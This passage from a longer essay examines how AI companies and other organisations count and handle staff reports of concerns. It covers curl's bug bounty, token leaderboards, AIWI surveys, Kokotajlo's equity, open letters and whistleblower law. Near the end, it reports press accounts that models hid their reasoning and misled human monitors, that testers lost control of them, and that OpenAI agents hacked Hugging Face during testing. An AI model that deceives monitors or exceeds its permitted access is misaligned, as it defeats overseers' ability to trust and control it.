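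In October 2025, FinCEN and the federal banking regulators sought to reduce unnecessary work by clarifying that a transaction close to the $10,000 threshold for cash reports doesn't by itself require a suspicious activity report. They also said that banks don't have to review separately after each report whether the activity has continued, or write down why they decided not to file.

The advice to document decisions not to file could lead banks to file more reports, because it reduces what they save by not filing. Suppose a report takes three hours, a memo explaining why there is no report takes two, and an hour costs $100. A bank that writes the memo saves only $100 by not filing. At the same odds as in the earlier banking example, it will file if the fine for a missed report is above $50,000. Without the memo, the bank saves $300 by not filing, so it will file only if the fine is above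 $150,000.

Even the higher threshold is tiny compared with the largest penalties. TD Bank agreed in 2024 to pay about $3 billion for years of widespread failures rather than one missed report, but that difference may not reassure a nervous compliance officer.

An AI developer could repeat the banks' mistake if it required managers to justify in writing each decision not to escalate a concern, since forwarding the concern would often be quicker.

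### What happened when curl paid for security flaws

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, used in billions of devices. From 2019, the project ran a bug bounty through the platform HackerOne. By 2025, anyone with a language model could produce a convincing bug report in minutes, and curl was among the first projects to struggle with these reports. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has written about the results on his blog in unusual detail.

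By January 2026, the bounty had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,150 each. The share of submissions that turned out to be real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025.

Stenberg said in July 2025 that three or four members of the small security team looked at each report, for between half an hour and three hours. Most of the team had other jobs. If a report takes 3.5 hours of their combined time, the team spends about 23 hours per confirmed vulnerability when 15% of reports are confirmed, and 70 hours when 5% are. Someone who filed a bad report lost almost nothing, and when 5% of reports were confirmed, each report earned about $58 on average.

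Stenberg estimated that about 20% of the submissions in 2025 were "AI slop", machine-written text describing a flaw that didn't exist. That can't account for the whole drop, because if the quality of the rest had stayed the same, the confirmed share would have fallen only from 15% to 12%. The other reports must have become worse too. Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled some of their authors, but that they had hidden it better.

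Reports made with AI could still be useful. In September 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of possible faults he had found with AI-based tools, and the project made about 50 fixes as a result. Most of the fixes were for real bugs that were not security vulnerabilities. Rogers had checked the tools' output, which many people hoping for a bounty had not done.

The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Stenberg wanted to remove the incentive to send in poorly researched ones, which he said took a toll on the people who had to read them. He also threatened to ban and publicly ridicule people who wasted the team's time.

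By April, he wrote that the slop had gone and that curl was receiving a growing number of good security reports, nearly all prepared with the help of AI. The share of reports that were confirmed had recovered to about its earlier level, he said. The team was still under heavy pressure, but now because so many reports deserved attention.

Reports to curl may have improved because ending the payments drove away people who only wanted money. But AI models also became much better at finding flaws in the same months, and the threat of ridicule may have put some people off. If reports to projects that kept paying improved as much, better models would be the likelier explanation.

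curl's experience affects the meaning of any report count. A written report used to be modest evidence that somebody thought a problem was worth an hour of their time. Machine-written reports weaken that evidence. Suppose 100 engineers file 14 reports a quarter between them, and one of them then sets up an AI agent that reads the test logs every night and files 60 more. The count rises to 74, although no one has become more willing to speak up. Some of the 60 may be important, so the company should read them.

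The company should count reports that come from a person's own worry separately from those that come from an automated search. The first kind is evidence about whether staff speak up, and the second is evidence about how thoroughly the company looks for faults. The two will often be hard to tell apart, since an engineer may ask a model to help write up a genuine worry. Asking "Did you suspect this before you used an AI tool?" would separate them better than trying to detect machine-written prose.

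### Leaderboards of AI use at Meta and OpenAI

AI companies have also ranked their own staff by an easily counted activity. In March 2026, The New York Times reported that employees at Meta and OpenAI were competing on internal leaderboards that ranked them by how many tokens they used. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The leaderboards measured how much staff used AI, not how many safety concerns they raised.

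The Information described one of Meta's leaderboards in April 2026. An employee had created it, and it gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". Some staff reportedly left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals. The leaderboard disappeared soon after the article.

The evidence of gaming comes from press reports that relied on people inside the company, so its scale is uncertain. A high token total can also be legitimate, because an engineer with a hard problem may need agents to work on it all night. It is also unclear how much anyone gained. Meta had told employees in late 2025 that their performance reviews would take "AI-driven impact" into account from 2026, according to Business Insider, but impact is not the same as token use. Some employees may have wanted to look good to their managers, and others may just have enjoyed winning.

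A leaderboard of safety reports might not produce gaming on the same scale. Unlike leaving an agent running, filing a safety report may accuse a colleague, and it could delay the work of people the reporter sees every day. Harmless reports would carry little of that social risk, though, and staff could also have an agent write them overnight.

### Who paid for a bad report

In all five cases, somebody other than the person who filed a bad report, or hid a true one, bore most of the cost.

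| Case | What the filer lost by filing badly | Who else paid |
|---|---|---|
| Rig cards | A few minutes of paid time | Crew whose real concerns got less attention |
| Injury records | Nothing, unless someone found out | Workers who went without treatment |
| Suspicious activity reports | The cost of filing | Investigators and innocent customers |
| curl's bounty | A few minutes, and later perhaps a ban | The security team |
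| Leaderboards | Nothing | The employer, which paid for the computing |

These cases suggest that reports can improve without charging or penalizing people who file bad ones. Filing with curl was still free after January 2026, yet the quality of reports rose. On the rig with full participation, writing a worthless card had no worse consequences for its author than on the Deepwater Horizon, yet the mariner who described the rig said that most cards were honest. Both changes removed some of the pressure to produce a number, and managers on the rig with full participation also used the cards to improve how the crew worked.

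The bigger problem on the Deepwater Horizon may have been that honest reports could hurt colleagues. Workers could meet the quota without upsetting anyone by inventing harmless observations, whereas describing a real mistake might have gotten a colleague fired. Workers at a site that pays a bonus for low injury counts can face a similar choice, because an honest report may cost the whole team money. A fee or penalty for bad reports would not reduce the harm that honest reports can do to coworkers.

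## What AI company staff say about reporting concerns

Many staff at AI developers apparently don't know how to file a report, whereas everyone who worked for Transocean on the Deepwater Horizon had to know how to file a card. In a survey by AIWI, 55% of respondents worked at companies that say they have a whistleblowing policy, but didn't know that it existed or where to find it. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, gave this figure in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a podcast interview from before Anthropic published its rules. He also said that the vast majority of respondents had no training on the subject and about half had little confidence in their own ability to judge risks.

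AIWI sent separate anonymous links to staff at each company through its own network, and also posted an open call. It collected no names or contact details. Koch gave no sample size or response rate, and the survey was still running. A rounded result of 55% requires at least 11 respondents. With 20 respondents chosen at random, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 77%. But AIWI did not choose its respondents at random, and people in its network may worry more about retaliation than their colleagues. They probably also know more about whistleblowing, in which case the survey understates how many staff have never heard of their company's channel.

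If the 55% figure is roughly right, a company's report count could be low simply because many staff don't know about its reporting channel. If 45% of staff know about it, a publicity campaign that reached everyone could raise the count to 2.2 times its old level with no change in the number of problems.

### Uneasy about asking

Some respondents knew too little about their company's whistleblowing procedures and didn't want to ask. One told AIWI that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". At least one former insider said that managers automatically found out when someone took whistleblowing training. If so, an engineer could attract suspicion just by learning how to report.

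Another respondent expected that using official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Koch told the podcast that he was rewording what people wrote, so the phrasing may not be the respondent's own. Indirect consequences can deter people as strongly as the threat of dismissal. For example, a 30% chance of losing a promotion worth $100,000 has the same expected cost as a 1.5% chance of losing $2 million. Indirect retaliation is also harder to prove, because a company can explain a dull assignment or a mediocre review in many ways.

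Respondents also worried about raising a false alarm, and none was confident that the government would understand a concern or act on it. In terms of the reporting rule, they expected a low chance that a report changes a decision (q) and a high chance of punishment (p). Staff have little information they could use to correct either estimate. As far as Koch knew, no frontier developer told its employees how many cases it had received, how many were still open or how satisfied the reporters were.

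AIWI also spoke with about 170 people who research AI governance and with a number of company insiders, but it hasn't said how many insiders. It has since designed a second survey with Coventry University, for staff at six developers, and promises to publish a report. To check that respondents are real employees, AIWI plans to ask trivial questions that only insiders could answer and to look for odd patterns in how people complete the form. On the survey page, AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but also says it monitors metadata on survey completion. The two statements may refer to different data, but the apparent contradiction could easily deter a nervous engineer from taking part.

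Researchers may find some companies harder to reach than others. Koch told Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that one AI company, which Koch did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over AIWI's campaign for published whistleblowing policies. If that company's staff then avoided the survey, the results would leave out people with a good reason to be afraid.

### Kokotajlo's $2 million

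The best-known case of personal stakes at an AI developer is Daniel Kokotajlo's. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, which put at risk about $2 million in vested equity (shares he had already earned). This was 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI.

After press coverage, OpenAI removed the clause and told former staff that it would release them from agreements not to criticise it unless those agreements were mutual. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should not have been in its exit documents and that he hadn't known about it. In July 2024, insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements seemed to require permission before they spoke to regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to stop staff from speaking to regulators, and published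 its first policy on raising concerns a few months later.

The engineer in the earlier example also stood to lose $2 million, but put the chance of losing it at 2%. Kokotajlo had paperwork threatening that loss if he didn't sign, so the risk must have looked far greater to him. If OpenAI was never going to enforce the clause, the real risk was small, but staff could only act on what they had read.

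The agreement's effect on reporting was probably indirect, because it applied to people who were leaving and did not directly punish anyone for using an internal channel. Former employees can describe what happened to their reports without fear of losing their jobs, and current staff could learn from them whether the channel works. An agreement that keeps people quiet after they leave deprives current staff of that information.

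In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns and that whistleblower laws, which mostly cover illegal conduct, didn't help with risks that weren't yet illegal. They asked for an anonymous way to reach company boards, regulators and an independent expert body. OpenAI replied that staff already had ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline.

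Seven of the letter's 13 signatories gave their names, and six stayed anonymous. Of the seven, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind still worked for either company. The anonymous signatures strongly suggest that the protection the letter asked for is important, but 13 people can't show how common fear of speaking openly was among thousands of staff.

### A dismissal with two explanations

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to her objections. It accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that almost no one can prove the firing was retaliation, and that this itself sends a message to everyone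 still at the company.

People who campaign for stronger protection are right that it is hard to prove a dismissal was retaliation. A dismissal soon after an objection is weak evidence on its own. Suppose 100 employees object to launches in a year, and the company dismisses 5% of its staff each year for unrelated reasons. There is about a 54% chance that at least one objector will lose their job within eight weeks of objecting, by coincidence. A company where people object freely will have more of these coincidences than one where nobody dares to.

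None of this settles what happened at OpenAI, but whichever side is right, colleagues who saw only the sequence of events may have become more afraid to object. An outside lawyer with access to the complaint, the personnel file and the people involved could give staff a more credible account than the company can, though privacy would limit what the lawyer could publish.

The executive's objections might not have appeared in any count either. A senior person who argues against a launch in a meeting has done what OpenAI's policy asks, but if nobody passed the argument on to compliance, OpenAI would have no record of a report to compare with the dismissal.

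### An employee who tried the form

Reporting can also be easy. Before Anthropic published its rules, an employee explained on a public forum how he would report a breach of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. He had forgotten the name of the internal link, so he searched for it and added aliases to help the next person. The link led to a two-page policy and an outside company's reporting platform, which he could open from a personal device or after leaving Anthropic. The platform gives each reporter a random password, so investigators can ask questions without knowing who is answering. He clicked through to the text box and stopped there to avoid filing a nuisance report.

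That is good evidence that the form worked and that staff could find it, but much weaker evidence about whether a frightened person would use it. This employee was comfortable discussing the system under his own name, and wrote that he would actually just post his concern in a suitable Slack channel, where colleagues already raised such questions occasionally. If everyone at Anthropic behaved like him, staff would speak up often and the count of formal reports would still be zero.

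Others on the forum asked about a report that only one person could have written. The employee had no solution beyond Anthropic's commitment not to retaliate. Forum users also asked where to take a complaint about the chief executive, Dario Amodei, since the alternative contact on the board was his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. The employee said he would suggest adding another board member. The rules Anthropic later published still list the president as the alternative contact.

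Publishing those rules was still an improvement, because people can now check how to report a concern before they need to. OpenAI published its fuller policy in January 2026, the same month it dismissed the safety executive.

Some Anthropic staff have raised concerns in public, not just on Slack. After Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, two current employees publicly supported parts of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports both statements. Evidently neither man expected to lose his job over them. A junior engineer might feel less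 safe, since Anthropic would find Hubinger and Marks hard to replace.

### Only the cases that became famous

Beri and Baker picked their 30 whistleblowing cases at random from lists by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. The cases come from 15 industries and date from 1978 to 2020, so none involves today's AI models. At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and about 80% of those were mid-level employees or executives.

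Half of them first reported the problem to someone outside the organisation, so an internal count would have missed their reports at that stage. At least 90% knew the general nature and scope of the wrongdoing, so their cases are a poor guide to how an engineer would act on a strange test result alone.

More than half of these whistleblowers suffered retaliation, but famous cases can make retaliation look much more common than it is. Journalists have a story when a company sacks a whistleblower, but usually not when it quietly fixes the problem. Suppose 1,000 people report problems inside their companies and 40 of them, or 4%, suffer retaliation. If 30 of those 40 become well known, but only 20 of the other 960 do, 60% of the famous cases will involve retaliation.

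The lists also leave out anyone who was too frightened to report. Beri and Baker tried to compensate by noting what was known about colleagues who had stayed silent, but found too little to publish. Only 13% sought anonymity, which they attribute to their sample, since a named person makes a better news story.

AIWI's own six cases with named whistleblowers also can't show how often internal channels fail or how often going public works. In all six, from companies such as Google, Facebook and Tesla, the person tried internal channels first and then went outside, and the company changed something as a result. But AIWI chose its cases after reviewing more than 70. If an internal report had solved the problem, there would probably have been no public case to choose, and if speaking out had achieved nothing, the case might not have seemed worth including.

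### Sixteen anonymous disclosures

AIWI also tracked 30 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which anonymous sources disclosed information about AI companies, and classed 16 as AI safety concerns. *Anonymous Sources* contrasts this with the smaller number of named cases AIWI had documented over nearly a decade. Anonymous disclosure may well be growing, as AI companies are larger and far more newsworthy than they were. But AIWI hasn't published a comparable count for earlier years, so the size of any increase is unknown.

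The total of 16 cases also depends on a broad definition. It includes slow progress on OpenAI's Stargate data centres and a Pentagon contract for xAI, and some of the sources were government officials rather than company staff. Counting only insiders who warned about dangerous models would give a much lower number. AIWI states that in each case internal channels were missing, inadequate or part of the problem, but it did not contact the companies to check.

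One case closely resembles the hypothetical engineer's concern about a test on an old version of a model. In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that the company had cut safety evaluations from months to days and had tested earlier versions of models instead of the ones it released. OpenAI replied that more efficient and automated testing had saved time, and that the versions were basically identical. With eight sources, the account is unlikely to rest on one person's misunderstanding of the schedule. But neither the number of sources nor the company's reply is enough to settle the technical question of whether the differences between versions mattered.

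It is unclear whether any of the eight had used OpenAI's hotline first. If all of them had, the company might have counted eight reports, or one report with seven duplicates. If they had only complained to their managers, it might have counted none.

### 1,134 signatures

On July 28, 2026, staff at several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support tools that could deliberately slow automated AI development. All 1,134 signatories worked at companies that build frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The number of signatories passed 1,300 by September.

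The GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), when it had 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Coxon, who resigned six weeks later, was among them.

Dario Amodei signed the open letter, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying it hoped to contribute to the work. Signing therefore did not put people at odds with their employers, yet 267 people, or 24%, signed anonymously. Some may have feared their managers anyway, and others may just have wanted to keep their names off a public list.

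An earlier letter had a higher share of anonymous signatures. In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI called on their companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands over surveillance and autonomous weapons. About half of the more than 450 signatories withheld their names, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in solidarity with Anthropic*. People may feel safer signing when their chief executive agrees with them. But nearly 90% of the February signatories worked at Google, compared with 17% in July, so the difference could also reflect Google's culture.

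A hotline would probably have recorded nothing from the July letter, because the signatories were worried about the speed of a whole industry, which no compliance officer can investigate or fix. If they had all tried to file reports, the number recorded would have depended on each company's definitions. OpenAI's 330 signatories could have produced 330 reports under its broad definition. Anthropic's 533 signatories could have produced no noncompliance reports, because the letter alleged no breach of the scaling policy. A grader who compared the two counts would conclude that OpenAI's staff were much more worried, or much more willing to speak.

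### Fears that the managers already know about

In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quoted a source who said there was "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing. In November, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to describe much wider alarm, with some insiders wanting training to stop. The sources said, according to a summary in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, that some internal models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, and that testers had sometimes been unable to keep models under control.

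OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. Two dozen sources can't show what most of the thousands of employees at the two companies think, and people with strong fears are more likely to talk to a reporter, but neither company dismissed the problem in its reply.

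Some of these worries, unlike those in the July letter, are specific enough to report. An engineer who sees a model mislead a monitor could write down the date, the test and the output. But the engineer may have no reason to, because the behaviour appeared in the company's own tests and managers already know about it. A report is most useful when it contains information the company doesn't already have. Many of the people who spoke to Axios seem to have disagreed with their leaders about how to respond to known facts, and a hotline is badly suited to settling such disagreements.

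Multiple employees also thought executives were out of touch with the severity of the risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*. Someone who believes this has little reason to send those executives another report, even a fully anonymous one. The number of reports could therefore stay low or fall while concern rises. Anonymous surveys would detect that rise much better, especially with separate questions about whether staff knew of an unreported problem and whether they disagreed with how leaders were handling a known one.

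### Who the law protects

An employee with something new to report may not have legal protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to California's SB 53 narrowed who it protects. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect more people and cover more kinds of concern.

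| | California's SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Pending in early November 2026 |
| People protected | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
| Dangers covered | Catastrophic risks: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Substantial and specific dangers to public health, public safety or national security |
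| Violations covered | Violations of SB 53 | Violations of federal law on AI |

If an OpenAI engineer had foreseen the Hugging Face breach and warned a government agency, SB 53 might not have protected the warning, because the likely damage was serious but far below 50 deaths or $1 billion. Sayidali and colleagues use the same incident to show the gap in federal law, which protects private-sector workers mainly when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws also protect workers only when they report a violation of the law, though New York's is an exception.

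Under rules like these, an engineer's legal protection can depend partly on word choice. Koch described a Google employee who lost his job after raising concerns about research misconduct. Google failed to get the case thrown out and eventually settled, which is not an admission that the dismissal was unlawful. Koch said the employee was lucky that his emails included the word "fraud", which helped him claim whistleblower protection. If staff learn from this case, they will start describing doubts as fraud or catastrophe to protect themselves. The share of reports that sound serious would then rise even if the problems stayed the same, and whoever triages them would find it harder to identify the ones that are serious.

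In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the legal research group LawAI advised California to leave out, or at least qualify, protection for people who report breaches of internal company policy. There is a reasonable case for caution, because companies may promise less if they face legal trouble over every broken promise. SB 53 does cover some broken promises, since it requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

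Staff can also report a company to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) if it has misled investors about safety. The SEC can pay a whistleblower 10–30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), though it awarded only $60 million in the 2025 financial year. Koch warned that somebody who goes to a journalist first may lose the award, because the information is no longer new.

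The federal bill would protect whistleblowers from retaliation but would not offer them rewards. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Grassley also tried to get the original bill through the Senate faster by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on November 5, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

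Its protection for contractors could matter a great deal, because AI developers rely on outsiders to test their models. Koch wasn't sure whether outside evaluators could use the companies' internal channels. His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, helped test GPT-4 for OpenAI in 2022 and thought the safety measures were ineffective. He says that he took his concerns to OpenAI's board and that the company then dropped him from the testing programme.
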